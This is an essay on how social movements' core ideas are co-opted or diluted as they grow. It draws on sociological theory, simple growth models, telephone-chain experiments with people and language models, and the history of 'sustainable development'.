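# Co-optation and dilution of core ideas in growing social movements

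## What co-optation and dilution mean, and how to measure them

Co-optation and dilution are two ways a social movement can lose its central ideas while appearing to win. In co-optation, an established body such as a government agency or a company takes up the movement's people or language but leaves its main demand unmet. In dilution, an idea loses content as it spreads, whether or not anyone intends the loss. Sociologists have written about co-optation since the 1940s, first in studies of public administration and later in studies of the labour, feminist and environmental movements. The same questions now arise about AI extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI systems escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. That idea has spread from a small circle of specialists to company statements and election campaigns.

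Co-optation and dilution need definitions because it is easy to accuse any movement that has changed since its early days of either one.

### Movements, frames and core ideas

*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) uses the political scientist Sidney Tarrow's definition of social movements: sustained challenges to powerholders in the name of a disadvantaged population under their jurisdiction or influence. "Sustained" excludes a riot or a single petition. "Disadvantaged population" fits trade unions better than campaigns for forests or future generations, so the definition covers environmentalism only if read loosely.

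A frame is a movement's account of what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done. Fuller's *What Works?* (2005), a review of research on nonviolent action, separates a frame's diagnostic part (the problem and its cause) from its prognostic part (the remedy). Fuller cites a study of homeless people's organisations in which every successful group had stated both parts clearly, but notes that little research connects framing with success.

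A movement's core idea is narrower than its frame. It consists of the claims and demands without which the founders would not recognise the movement's aim. The frame can change a good deal while the core idea stays the same. American suffragists in the mid-nineteenth century argued mainly from equal rights. By 1900 many suffragists also argued that women voters would clean up city government, but the demand for the vote had not changed. Founders can be wrong, and they often disagree with one another, so any list of core claims is open to dispute. The practical safeguard is to write the list before looking at what later adopters did with the idea.

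### Four kinds of change

The Colorado Fuel and Iron Company's response to a strike by its miners is a clear case of co-optation. In 1915, a year after militiamen and company guards killed strikers and members of their families at Ludlow, the company gave its miners elected representatives and joint committees with management. It still refused to recognise their union, a main demand of the strike.

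Dilution can happen without anyone intending it. Fuller writes that since the 1970s, American organisers of mass civil disobedience have tended to tell the police beforehand which law they will break, how and when, and the police have generally been polite in return. According to one influential account that she reports, earlier movements of the poor had won by withholding things that institutions depended on, such as work, rent or obedience to the law. Arrests arranged in advance retain little of that disruptive power. Presumably the organisers wanted nobody hurt and the police wanted to avoid trouble, and neither had to intend to weaken the tactic.

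Compromise is distinct from both co-optation and dilution. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to British women over 30 who met a property qualification. Suffragists accepted the offer and kept asking for equal terms, which they got in 1928. A compromise and a diluted demand can produce the same law, but researchers can tell them apart by asking what supporters would still want after it passes. The suffragists could name what they had not won, whereas people who hold a diluted version of a demand cannot, because the version that reached them never included the missing part.

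A movement may also deliberately change its core ideas. In 1995 the British Labour Party voted at a special conference to replace Clause IV of its constitution, which had committed it to common ownership of industry. Many members thought this was a betrayal, but they knew what the party was giving up and had a chance to vote against it. That makes the change an open revision rather than dilution, though a later observer may still judge that it abandoned the founders' aim.

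### Co-optation from the organisation's side and from the challenger's

The standard definition of co-optation comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949): the absorption of new elements into an organisation's leadership or policy-making structure to avert threats to its stability or existence. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate power and develop the land of a poor river basin. The agency needed local support, so it ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their allies among the better-off farmers. It gained their support, but its farm policy also came to suit them, sometimes at the expense of other federal programmes meant for poorer farmers.

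Selznick therefore distinguished formal co-optation, in which outsiders receive titles and a public share of responsibility without power, from informal co-optation, in which the organisation quietly gives real influence to outsiders strong enough to hurt it. His definition covers both, whether or not the newcomers get what they wanted, and in the informal kind they often do. This makes it broader than what activists usually mean when they complain of being co-opted.

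William Gamson, another American sociologist, looked at co-optation from the challengers' side in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He studied 53 American groups that had challenged some authority between 1800 and 1945. For each group, he asked whether its opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or in its aftermath. Combining the two answers gives four possible outcomes.

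| | New advantages | Few or no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accept the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Opponents do not accept the group** | Preemption | Collapse |

Co-optation here means that the authorities give a movement's representatives a place in decision-making but grant none of the advantages the movement sought. Under preemption, they grant the advantages but continue to exclude the people who asked for them. Preemption is very bad for an activist's career, but it may be much better than co-optation for the movement's core idea.

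By Fuller's account, 26 of the 53 groups (49 per cent) won most or all of the new advantages they sought. This figure is a poor measure of how common co-optation is, because it combines full responses with preemptions and leaves co-optations and collapses together in the other 27. Gamson's own analysis also does little to explain what causes co-optation. Giugni (1994) points out in *The outcomes of social movements* that Gamson hardly used the fourfold scheme in his statistics, which mostly treat acceptance and new advantages as separate measures of success.

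Gamson found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and that groups seeking to replace their opponents did worse than groups that wanted something from them. If that is right, a movement has a standing reason to dilute its programme. Several reanalyses of Gamson's data supported him at least in part, but Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, while broad national crises did. Giugni reports that critics also faulted Gamson for not separating objective success from participants' perception of it. This matters for dilution because a group that shrinks its demand and then wins what is left may well see the result as a victory.

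### What can happen to a concept

Co-opting a person can mean giving them a committee seat, but what it means to co-opt an idea is less obvious. The term tends to cover three different events, which are appropriation, dilution and reinterpretation. Feminism offers clear cases of all three, and Sara de Jong and Susanne Kimm published a research agenda on its co-optation in 2017.

Appropriation means using a concept for somebody else's purpose. In a November 2001 radio address, Laura Bush, the wife of the US president, said the war on terrorism was also a fight for the rights and dignity of women. She could use the claim about women's rights to support a war without diluting the claim.

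"Emotional labour" is a case of dilution. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term in 1983 for managing one's feelings as part of a paid job, as when a flight attendant stays cheerful with a rude passenger. In popular use, it now also covers remembering birthdays and organising the housework. Most of the people who broadened the term were sympathetic to feminism, but in their use it lost its link to wages and employers.

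Reinterpretation keeps the demand but changes the reasons for it. In 2006 the World Bank launched a plan titled *Gender Equality as Smart Economics*. Equality was still the goal, but the title justifies it by its economic return, while most feminists had justified it as a matter of justice. Both arguments support equality when it brings an economic return, but when it doesn't, someone who learned only the economic argument has no reason left to want it.

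Counting how much of an idea survives will detect dilution. It will detect reinterpretation only if the count includes the reasons behind the demands as well as the demands themselves. It can miss appropriation entirely, because the borrowed words may be accurate.

### Fidelity, extensiveness and reach

The most useful tools for such a count come from research on business. In *Made to Fit*, Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) argue that few management practices pass from company to company unchanged, whereas most earlier models treated a practice as a fixed thing that firms either adopt or reject. They describe the changes along two dimensions. Fidelity, which captures change in kind, is how closely the adopted version resembles the one before it. Extensiveness, which captures change in degree, or "dosage", is how far the adopter carries the practice through its own operations.

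Their running example is total quality management, a programme built on customer focus, continuous improvement and teamwork. A firm's adaptation is "full and true" if it applies all three principles in every department, and "low-dosage" if it applies them faithfully in only one. It is "tailored" if the firm rebuilds the programme to suit itself and then runs it everywhere, and "distant" if the firm does a little of something that only loosely resembles the programme.

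Reach, the number of people or organisations that have taken up some version of an idea, is separate from both dimensions. A movement can have high reach even if every adopter has taken up the idea at a low dose. Membership figures and opinion polls mostly measure reach. A company also adds to reach when it adopts a policy on paper without changing its practice, which sociologists call decoupling.

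Ansari and colleagues measure fidelity against the previous version of a practice, and use the original prototype as a second benchmark. The choice of benchmark makes a large difference over a long chain. Suppose each adopter keeps 90 per cent of what the last one passed on, and nobody goes back to the source. Each version looks faithful to the one before it, but 48 per cent of the original is left after seven steps and 35 per cent after ten. Ansari and colleagues say that at some point it makes more sense to call a practice different than adapted. The same is true of ideas, and a researcher has to judge where that point is.

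*Made to Fit* also explains why adopters change what they receive. A practice may clash with the adopter's technology, its values, or the interests of the people who hold power inside it, and changing the practice is usually easier than changing the organisation. When the clash is technical, the paper predicts that early adopters will copy closely, because they know too little to experiment, and that later adopters will change more. Other theorists expect variety to shrink as pressure to conform grows. The timing remains an open question for social movements, because *Made to Fit* illustrates its propositions with published cases but does not test them, and because beliefs are harder to inspect than a quality-control department.

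### A thousand people or a million

For many purposes, multiplying the number of people in a movement by the share of its idea they hold is a poor measure of how well the movement is doing, because parts of an idea held by different people don't add up to the whole idea. By this measure, a million people who hold 10 per cent of the idea score 100,000 and 1,000 people who hold 90 per cent score 900, so the larger group scores 111 times higher.

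If the idea has ten parts, each of the thousand holds nine and each of the million holds one. In a referendum, the large movement brings a million votes and the small one a thousand, provided that the one part the million hold is enough to settle how they vote. But if drafting a law without loopholes takes someone who understands at least eight parts, the small movement has a thousand people who can do it and the large one has none. The same is true of any task that requires one person to understand between two and nine parts.

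If the task needs all ten parts of the idea, no one in either movement can do it alone. Two members of the small movement can do it together if they are missing different parts. Ten members of the large movement could also do it if each knew a different part and they found each other. But if they all learned the idea from the same slogan, they all know the same part, and more recruits who learn it from that slogan will not supply the other nine.

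Real campaigns usually need both the votes and the drafting. A movement that keeps its thousand and adds a million is better off than either of the two above, so low average fidelity does not prove harm. Growth becomes harmful if it damages the thousand, for instance because newcomers outvote them or leaders start to believe the simplified message. A million people who each hold one part of the idea are also easy to satisfy. An official body can concede that part, or seem to, and most of them will stop campaigning, so dilution can make co-optation easier.

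The percentages are convenient but only a rough guide, because they count every part of an idea equally when some parts matter more than others. For example, someone who accepted nine-tenths of the case against slavery but left out the conclusion that it should end would score 90 per cent.

### The objection from authenticity

Some scholars would rather drop the word "co-optation" altogether. *The inner struggle* (Guevara Fino, 2025) reports their argument that the concept introduces a vague notion of authenticity and judges activists morally, using categories that have little to do with how those activists experience politics. These critics prefer to keep morality and politics apart. A sociologist who calls a campaigner co-opted for taking a post in a ministry has decided from outside what the real movement was, while the campaigner may see the post as the natural next step in her work.

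Guevara Fino answers that activists themselves already experience co-optation in terms of responsibility and blame, so an account that leaves those terms out describes their experience badly. He thinks existing theories of authenticity miss this, and he proposes "moral authenticity", the importance people place on acting in line with the kind of person they aspire to be. *Valuing the Cause* (2020) deals with a quite different kind of authenticity, that of an organisation in the eyes of others. There, authenticity is judged against an ideal of civil society or of institutions, and deliberate attempts to proclaim one's own authenticity often backfire.

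The reply counters the claim that moral terms are foreign to activism. It is less useful for deciding whether co-optation has taken place, because the campaigner in the ministry may be living up to her own ideals in full while the ministry ignores everything her movement asked for. An outsider can investigate whether the demand was met without judging her character, and can investigate fidelity in the same way. Ansari and colleagues chose the word "fidelity" over "accuracy" because it doesn't assume that the original version was the right one. The critics do have a point that choosing which demand counts as the main one still requires judgement. The campaigner and the sociologist may disagree about that choice, and neither can settle it by measurement.

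## What fast growth does to a movement's shared understanding

Fast growth can weaken a movement's shared understanding in two ways. Newcomers may arrive faster than anyone can teach them, and the idea may lose content as people pass it on. Either can happen without the other. If a monastery admits many novices at once and has them all read the founder's rule, it has many beginners, but they all learn directly from the source. A folk song can change a great deal over a few generations of singers, even in a village where nobody new moves in.

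### How many members are new

Suppose a movement's membership multiplies by k every year and nobody leaves. If it had N members a year ago, it has kN now, so 1/k of its current members were already there and the other 1 − 1/k joined within the past year. When membership grows by a fifth each year (k = 1.2), 17 per cent of members are new. When it doubles, 50 per cent are new, and when it grows fivefold, 80 per cent are.

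As growth speeds up, the number of newcomers per older member rises faster than newcomers' share of the membership. A movement that grows by a factor of k each year gains k − 1 newcomers for every member who was there a year ago. At k = 1.2, five older members can share the teaching of one newcomer, but at k = 5 each older member has four to teach, and most of those teachers are beginners too. After two years of growing fivefold each year, only 1/k², or 4 per cent, of members have been there the whole time, compared with 69 per cent at k = 1.2.

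Most movements lose members, so assuming that nobody leaves understates the share of newcomers. If a movement grows by a factor of k in a year and a fraction q of last year's members drop out, the share of newcomers is 1 − (1 − q)/k. With 30 per cent dropping out, a movement that doubles is 65 per cent new, and one whose total hasn't changed is still 30 per cent new.

Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the American student left in the 1960s, grew from about 2,500 members at the end of 1964 to about 10,000 the following autumn. Even if nobody had left, about three-quarters of the members would have been new. Todd Gitlin, a former president of the group who became a sociologist, later argued that many recruits had formed their idea of it from news coverage before they joined.

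The number of newcomers doesn't show how much they know, since some may have read extensively before joining. Estimating a movement's shared understanding from that number requires a model of who joins, how they learn and who leaves.

### Harrison and Carroll's simulation

The American organisation researchers J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll built such a model in *Keeping the Faith* (1991), with companies and other formal organisations in mind. Each simulated member has a score, which can be put on a scale from 0 to 1, for how fully they accept the organisation's norms and values.

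The organisation recruits from applicants whose scores vary, and a selective employer takes those who already fit. Socialisation then changes the scores, as managers pull everyone towards the official culture and colleagues pull one another towards their own average. Some people leave for reasons unrelated to fit, but those who fit badly are more likely to leave, which Harrison and Carroll call alienation. The organisation then recruits again to replace the people who left and to fill new places, the number of which depends on its growth rate.

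A much simpler version than theirs can be solved by hand. Ignore departures, let recruits arrive with a score of c, and let a year of socialisation close a fraction s of each existing member's gap to a perfect score. If last year's average was M, then a year later 1/k of the members are old hands averaging M + s(1 − M), and the rest are recruits averaging c. The average stops changing when it reaches

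M = (s + (k − 1)c) / (s + k − 1).

With s = 0.5, so that training halves the gap each year, the average settles at these levels:

| Yearly growth (k) | Recruits start at 0.3 | Recruits start at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Moving from slow to very fast growth cuts the average by more than half when recruits start at 0.3, but by about a fifth when they start at 0.7. Better training raises the average only slightly at the highest speed, because four-fifths of the members haven't had any yet. If training closed 90 per cent of the gap each year instead of half, the average for poorly matched recruits at k = 5 would rise from 0.38 to 0.43.

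The full simulation is more complex, but growth still acts by raising the proportion of half-socialised members. Shrinking organisations could end up more united, since they hired few people and the worst-fitting members tended to leave. Most of the simulated cultures settled at a steady level despite constant turnover. Growth did least harm where the other processes were strong. LaPlante (2006), reporting on a later book by Carroll and Harrison, lists the strongest influences on whether two merged companies come to share a culture: selective hiring, socialisation by management, and the departure of people who don't fit. In merger simulations with the same model, growth slowed the blending of the two cultures and shrinkage helped it.

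In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison let every member influence every other and made the strength of each tie depend on how similar the two people were. These networks also became stable as people came and went, but a stable culture can still be weak. In the simple version above, an average of 0.38 is just as stable as one of 0.91.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to movements. A company can turn applicants away and make life unpleasant for people who don't fit. Most movements take anyone who turns up, and people can use a movement's name without joining, which removes two of the model's strongest protections. But few people join an animal rights group for the salary, so its recruits may start with higher scores than a company's.

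The bigger problem is that the score measures agreement with a fixed culture, so it can't show when newcomers fully accept a simplified version of the idea, or when teachers' own version has gradually changed.

### What retelling removes

Losses compound along a chain of retellings, as they do along a chain of adopters. If each person passes on 80 per cent of what they heard, about a third (0.8⁵) is left after five retellings. Someone who read the source once and retained 80 per cent of it would have more than twice as much.

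Hearing the idea from several people helps, but less than one might expect. If separate five-step chains lose different parts at random, someone who hears the idea through two of them gets 55 per cent of the original, and someone who hears it through four gets just under the 80 per cent that one reading provides.

Growth also lengthens the chain of people between the founders and the average member, because more people learn from someone who has only just learned. If the founders hold the whole idea and each newcomer learns 80 per cent of what a randomly chosen member from the year before holds, the average share that members hold is multiplied each year by 1 − 0.2(1 − 1/k). Here k is the factor by which membership grows each year.

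| Yearly growth (k) | New members | Size after five years | Average share of the idea after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 2.5 times | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 32 times | 59% |
| 5 | 80% | 3,125 times | 42% |

If every newcomer read the source instead, the average would not fall below 80 per cent, however fast the movement grew. The calculation assumes that all parts of an idea are equally easy to lose, and the 80 per cent figure is also an assumption. Experiments can test both.

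### The triclosan chains

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment on what happens to information about a risk as it passes through a chain of conversations. The risk was triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical whose safety was disputed. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views on triclosan, then discussed it with a second participant for as long as they liked. The second then talked to a third, and so on. The researchers ran 15 chains, analysed up to ten people in each, and sorted everything the speakers mentioned into 61 units of information.

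In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units and the second repeated 13. Three of the original units reached the end, all distorted, along with two of the seven that people had added along the way. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two steps. After that, each unit had about a 20 per cent chance of being lost at each step, so 80 per cent retention is a fair guess for the middle of a chain but too high for the start.

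The chains also grew less alike. The first speakers had all just read the same articles, yet on average 53 per cent of what one mentioned was missing from what another said. Among the tenth speakers, the figure was 87 per cent. One group ended up talking about Greenpeace protests, another about breast-feeding, and a third about damage to the environment.

Attitudes lasted better than facts. The researchers marked each sentence as reassuring, alarming or neutral, and on their fitted curves about 11 per cent of the reassuring statements remained at the tenth position, against 24 per cent of the alarming ones. Listeners moved towards whatever slant they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe the shift with a simple equation:

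new view = old view + s × (message − old view).

Views are scored from 0 (not dangerous) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and a message is scored by the share of its non-neutral statements that are alarming. The fraction of the gap between the two that a listener moves towards the message, s, was about 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.5 and hears a message that is 80 per cent alarming would therefore move to about 0.64, and would then tend to add their own slant when passing the message on.

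The researchers simulated this loop on a computer. When a neutral message passed through a chain of worried people, it became alarming and then stopped changing anyone's mind. Even in a neutral group, a neutral message could end up at either extreme because later speakers amplified random changes.

The experiment is weaker evidence for a general rule that negative information spreads best. The participants knew almost nothing about triclosan, so the researchers inferred their starting views from their attitudes to chemicals in food and cosmetics, which on average leaned towards worry. The tilt towards alarm in their messages may reflect what these people already believed. The individual data fit that reading loosely, since people who rated triclosan as more dangerous afterwards also tilted their messages more towards alarm, with a correlation of 0.25.

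Two network experiments found the opposite tendency, toward reassurance. Participants could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals while a simulated disaster might or might not be coming. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, safe signals spread faster than danger signals, and it made no meaningful difference whether they were true. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, when a disaster was on its way, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds, once players had experience of the game. Members of a movement that warns of something slow or unprecedented have few chances to learn from experience in this way.

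### Language models as links

Researchers have since built chains out of language models, which makes much longer chains practical. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news story about library renovations and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, which received the same instruction. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each.

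On average, 8.8 of the story's 26 details (34 per cent) survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and after that the text hardly changed. A steady loss of 20 per cent a step would have left nothing, so the constant-loss calculation greatly overestimates the long-run loss in these chains. A small core that was easy to pass on lasted. The name of the city survived in every chain, but half of the hedged phrases and claims were gone after one step, and percentages and quotations disappeared almost as quickly.

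Losing the hedges did not always make a text sound more certain. In a second test, Ghafouri and Ferrara started from ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolute. The versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness and all ended near 4.4, so a reader at the end of the chain could hardly tell whether the original author had been guessing or sure.

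A passage that set out three views on data privacy fared worse. By a keyword measure, the final texts kept fewer than one of the three views on average, and only 59 per cent still mentioned any trade-off.

Some of this loss comes from the instruction to share "the important parts", which invites summarising. But other work suggests that the problem isn't limited to one prompt. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) used translation, a task meant to preserve everything, and found more distortion in longer chains and often in those that mixed several languages or models. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that models also shift texts towards particular levels of qualities such as positivity and difficulty, and warns that a bias too small to notice in one output can grow as a text is retold.

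The human triclosan chains each kept different details, so a listener who compared them could recover some of what any one had lost. Copies of a single model tend to drop the same kinds of detail, so comparing ten of its summaries would recover much less.

### Four directions in which ideas mutate

These experiments show what disappears but only partly explain why one altered version of an idea spreads better than another. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks to humanity's future, proposes that ideas tend to evolve towards simplicity, salience, usefulness and perceived usefulness, though it calls many of its claims somewhat speculative.

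Its best real example concerns simplicity. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, popularised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. It always saw this as one strategy among many and thought only a minority should pursue it. But the simplified version was easier to remember and write about, and 80,000 Hours became known mainly for recommending earning to give. By its own account, this put off people who would otherwise have been interested. Simplicity also has the strongest experimental evidence of the four, since messages got shorter in both the triclosan chains and Ghafouri and Ferrara's news chains.

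Salience means standing out, often by provoking strong emotion. Convergence Analysis imagines an AI researcher who gives reasons for thinking carefully about existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. In this example, the newspaper reports that circulate most predict extinction within 20 years, carry a picture of the Terminator and leave out everything the researcher said about reducing the risk. The evidence is mixed. Alarming statements outlasted reassuring ones in the triclosan chains, but reassuring ones had the advantage in the network games, and Ghafouri and Ferrara's models toned emotion down.

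It is usually good when ideas and designs become more useful as people pass them on. In 2008 the psychologists Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had chains of people make paper aeroplanes and spaghetti towers, and the later designs were better than the early ones. Each maker could see whether the plane flew or the tower stood up. Political ideas can seldom be tested so directly, and they can be useful without being accurate. Convergence Analysis points out that a belief may help someone show loyalty to a group, which can favour more extreme versions of the belief whether or not they are accurate.

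An idea can also spread because it merely seems useful. "This treatment cures cancer" looks more valuable than the same claim with a note that the sample was small and unrepresentative. Ghafouri and Ferrara have some evidence for this. People who read texts that had been retold 100 times found them more credible and polished than the originals, though they remembered fewer facts.

The scheme is weak because it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If the short version wins, the explanation is simplicity, and if a longer and more frightening one wins, it is salience. The scheme also has trouble explaining the triclosan chains, where the same six articles led to very different conversations. If selection were the main cause of change, the chains should have become more alike. Convergence Analysis also allows for random change but expects its effects to be small, whereas they look large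 in the triclosan experiment.

### How far a laboratory chain resembles a movement

The triclosan speakers heard the message once, from one person, and couldn't look anything up. Members of a movement can go back to the source, compare accounts and correct one another.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested the effect of reintroducing the original source partway through a chain of retellings. They set up 14 chains of eight people who passed on written messages, half about nuclear power and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Each chain split at the sixth position, where one person saw only the previous message and another saw both that message and the original articles.

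Rereading the articles made messages much more accurate. Among writers who saw the articles again, 20 per cent of statements were distorted, compared with 61 per cent among those who didn't. The writers who reread also put more new material into their messages. Rereading had much less effect on slant. In the nuclear chains, messages at the sixth position were more negative than those at the first whether or not the writers had seen the articles again, and the sixth messages did not differ significantly between the two groups.

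The experiment had only seven nuclear chains, so it could easily have missed a moderate reduction in bias from going back to the source. Still, it suggests that people who first meet an idea through others may read the original with those people's emphasis in mind. On that evidence, giving members the founding text after a year is a poor substitute for giving it to them when they join.

Participants who already knew more about the topic changed their opinions less in response to negative messages, and the messages they wrote were less negative overall. But Jagiello and Hills didn't assign knowledge at random, so better-informed people may have differed in other ways too.

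Mutual correction also depends on having knowledgeable members in each group, and fast growth makes them scarce. If membership grows fivefold each year and members mix at random, about a third of five-person groups contain nobody with a year's experience (0.8⁵). If membership only doubles each year (k = 2), 3 per cent do. The proportion is probably higher in real movements, since a new branch in a new town may consist entirely of newcomers, who can correct one another only by comparing what they have each heard.

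Experiments on language models can separate some causes that experiments on people tend not to. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measures how well models pass on knowledge of a task whose rules the experimenters know, with controls that distinguish losses in the chain from losses in the message. The distinction applies to people too. Someone may retell an idea badly because they had only two minutes or because they never understood it, and more time would help only in the first case.

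Motivation is harder to reproduce in a laboratory. The triclosan participants received 15 euros and had no reason to care about getting the story right, whereas activists may discuss the same idea every week for years, which should help them retain its content. But activists tend to spend their time with people who agree with them. In Moussaïd and colleagues' simulation, chains of like-minded people amplified their existing slant more than mixed chains did, and the original message eventually had almost no influence on those people's views. Members of a movement could therefore stay equally worried for years while their accounts of what worries them increasingly differ.

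## What vagueness did to the idea of sustainable development

The standard definition of sustainable development, from a 1987 United Nations report, was loose enough for people with opposed aims to accept, and they then acted on different readings of it. The idea changed even though the wording has stayed the same, so errors in retelling explain little of the change.

### From limits to growth to the Brundtland report

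In the early 1970s, "sustainable" was used mostly by people who thought economic growth had to slow down or stop. *Blueprint for Survival* (1972), published by the British magazine *The Ecologist*, argued that an industrial way of life built on expansion could not last on finite resources. Economists such as Herman Daly described a steady-state economy that would keep its use of materials and energy low and pursue "qualitative development" instead of "quantitative growth". Many supporters of the idea also wanted wealth to be shared more fairly.

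At the UN's first large environmental conference, in Stockholm in 1972, delegates treated growth and environmental protection as a trade-off. As the political economist Joy Paton recounts in *What's Left of Sustainable Development?*, leaders of developing countries suspected that rich countries' concern about pollution would hold back their own development.

UN officials looked for a middle ground. Maurice Strong, who had run the Stockholm conference and then led the UN Environment Programme, took up the term "eco-development". Its radical version meant development within the limits of local ecosystems, but Strong argued that it should mean better and sounder growth. By the end of the decade, Paton writes, arguments about limits had disappeared from mainstream debate. The *World Conservation Strategy* of 1980, which popularized the phrase "sustainable development", still called for a new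 international economic order and a new environmental ethic.

In 1983 the UN set up the World Commission on Environment and Development under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. She chose Jim MacNeill as its secretary-general. He was the environment director of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies that was promoting markets and growth as complements to environmental protection. The commission's report, *Our Common Future* (1987), accepted that there were limits but not that they were absolute. It argued that technology and social organisation could improve "to make way for a new era of economic growth".

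In 15 years, the vocabulary of sustainability had passed from people who wanted economic growth to end to the Brundtland commission, which wanted more of it. Whether this diluted the idea depends on who counts as its founders. If they were the steady-state economists, the idea had lost its central claim before most people heard of it, but if they were the commission, it had not yet been diluted.

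### The words that opposed parties could accept

The commission defined sustainable development as development that meets "the needs of the present without compromising ..." to meet their own. *Sustainable development*, an Open University teaching text, says this definition is hard to disagree with but can be interpreted in many ways.

Much of the vagueness of "sustainable development" comes from the word "needs". A government in a poor country can take it to mean electricity, roads and factories, while a campaigner in a rich country can take it to mean that people should consume no more than they need. Redclift (2005), in *Sustainable Development (1987–2005)*, points out that needs also change over time and differ between cultures, partly because development itself changes what people expect. This means nobody can know exactly which needs of future generations to protect.

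"Development" is just as vague, since it can mean a larger economy or a better life. The sentence doesn't mention nature, and "ability" leaves open what the present generation must pass on, which might be forests or the money and machinery to manage without them.

The World Commission on Environment and Development opened its chapter *Sustainable Development* with the definition, then immediately gave it some content by adding two concepts. The first was need, with "overriding priority" for the essential needs of the world's poor. The second was that technology and social organisation limit what the environment can provide. The commission also warned that "interpretations will vary", though it expected them to share certain features.

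People who quote only the famous sentence leave out the priority for the poor and the limits. Even those limits were flexible, because anyone who expected technology to improve could expect them to loosen. Major institutions quickly accepted the idea. The World Bank announced in 1988 that sustainable development would be central to its policy goals, and a year later the G7 group of rich countries endorsed it as a way to make growth compatible with environmental protection.

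### Weak and strong sustainability

Economists later named two interpretations of what a generation must pass on. Weak sustainability allows people to replace natural assets with things they build, as long as total wealth does not fall. Strong sustainability requires that the stock of natural assets not fall, however much people build.

Suppose a country starts with 100 units of natural capital, such as forests, soil and fisheries, and 100 units of built capital, such as roads and factories. A generation later it has 80 units of natural capital and 130 of built capital. The country passes the weak test because its total capital has risen from 200 to 210, but it fails the strong test because its natural capital has fallen.

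The weak test also depends on prices. If one unit of natural capital is worth *p* units of built capital, total wealth changes by

30 − 20*p*.

The country passes if *p* is 1.5 or lower. At 1.6 its total wealth falls by 2 units and it fails, even though its forests and factories haven't changed. Forests are hard to price because nobody pays for much of what they do, such as protecting watersheds. An official who wants the country to pass therefore has some room to choose a value of *p* that is low enough.

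Taken literally, the strong test is very demanding, because it forbids any net loss of nature even where people could easily replace what they lost. A compromise is to protect only "critical natural capital", meaning assets that built capital cannot replace. If the critical part of the country's original 100 units comes to 70, and all of it is among the remaining 80, the country passes this third test. Applying the test requires someone to decide which forests are critical.

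The tests differ enough to affect how we judge history as well as policy. The weak test could justify most of the deforestation of the United States from colonial times to the twentieth century, because the cleared land and timber helped to build a rich economy. The Brundtland definition doesn't settle which test applies. The commission insisted that development depends on the environment, which favours the strong test, but its confidence in technology favours the weak one.

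### Three charges against the term

The political scientist David Victor, in *Recovering Sustainable Development* (2006), thinks the problems with the idea of sustainable development began at the 1992 UN summit on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro. The summit drew 170 governments and more than 100 heads of state. It produced a long action plan, Agenda 21, and a short statement of principles, the Rio Declaration.

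Victor blames interest groups and the rule of consensus. When everyone at a summit must agree, a group can most easily get its own item into the plan by accepting everyone else's. The summit's secretariat estimated that Agenda 21 might cost $600 billion a year in new spending, including $125 billion in foreign aid, but the plan set no priorities. A government with a little more aid to spend could not use it to decide between building water treatment plants and fighting corruption.

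The second principle of the Rio Declaration grants states a sovereign right to exploit their own resources but also makes them responsible for preventing damage beyond their borders. Developing countries read it as support for their freedom of action, Victor says, and environmental groups from rich countries read it as creating international duties, so both could leave Rio satisfied.

He proposes returning to what he regards as Brundtland's original purpose and putting poverty first. He complains that environmentalists from rich countries captured the agenda. The Global Environment Facility, a fund created in 1991, was spending two-thirds of its resources on climate change and biodiversity. It promoted solar and wind power when 1.6 billion people had no electricity and, in his view, would often have gained more from diesel generators and grid extensions.

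Paton makes nearly the opposite accusation, that supporters of growth and free markets took over an ecological idea. The two disagree partly because Victor measures the loss from the 1987 wording, while Paton measures it from the work of the steady-state economists of the 1970s. Victor's evidence convincingly shows that the summits produced incoherent plans. It is less convincing as evidence that a clear idea declined, because the 1987 wording was already broad enough for all sides to adopt. Victor concedes that the deterioration was probably unavoidable.

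Redclift objects to the appearance of agreement about sustainable development. By 2005, campaigners for global equality, huge corporations and local housing associations were all using the term to justify what they did, and some of their definitions were incompatible. The usual response was that everyone needs sustainable development but each culture may define it for itself. This works only until the definitions conflict. If one society counts clean air and open spaces among its needs and another wants more material wealth even at the cost of pollution, somebody has to decide between them.

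Redclift wants people to ask what they are trying to sustain. It could be the stock of natural resources, or the present level of production or consumption. Someone who wants to sell more cars and someone who wants fewer cars on the road can both call their plans sustainable. Redclift worries more that the term has several full meanings than that it has none. He also worries that using one word for all of them hides who is harmed. Rich countries, for example, send toxic waste and dirty technology to poorer ones.

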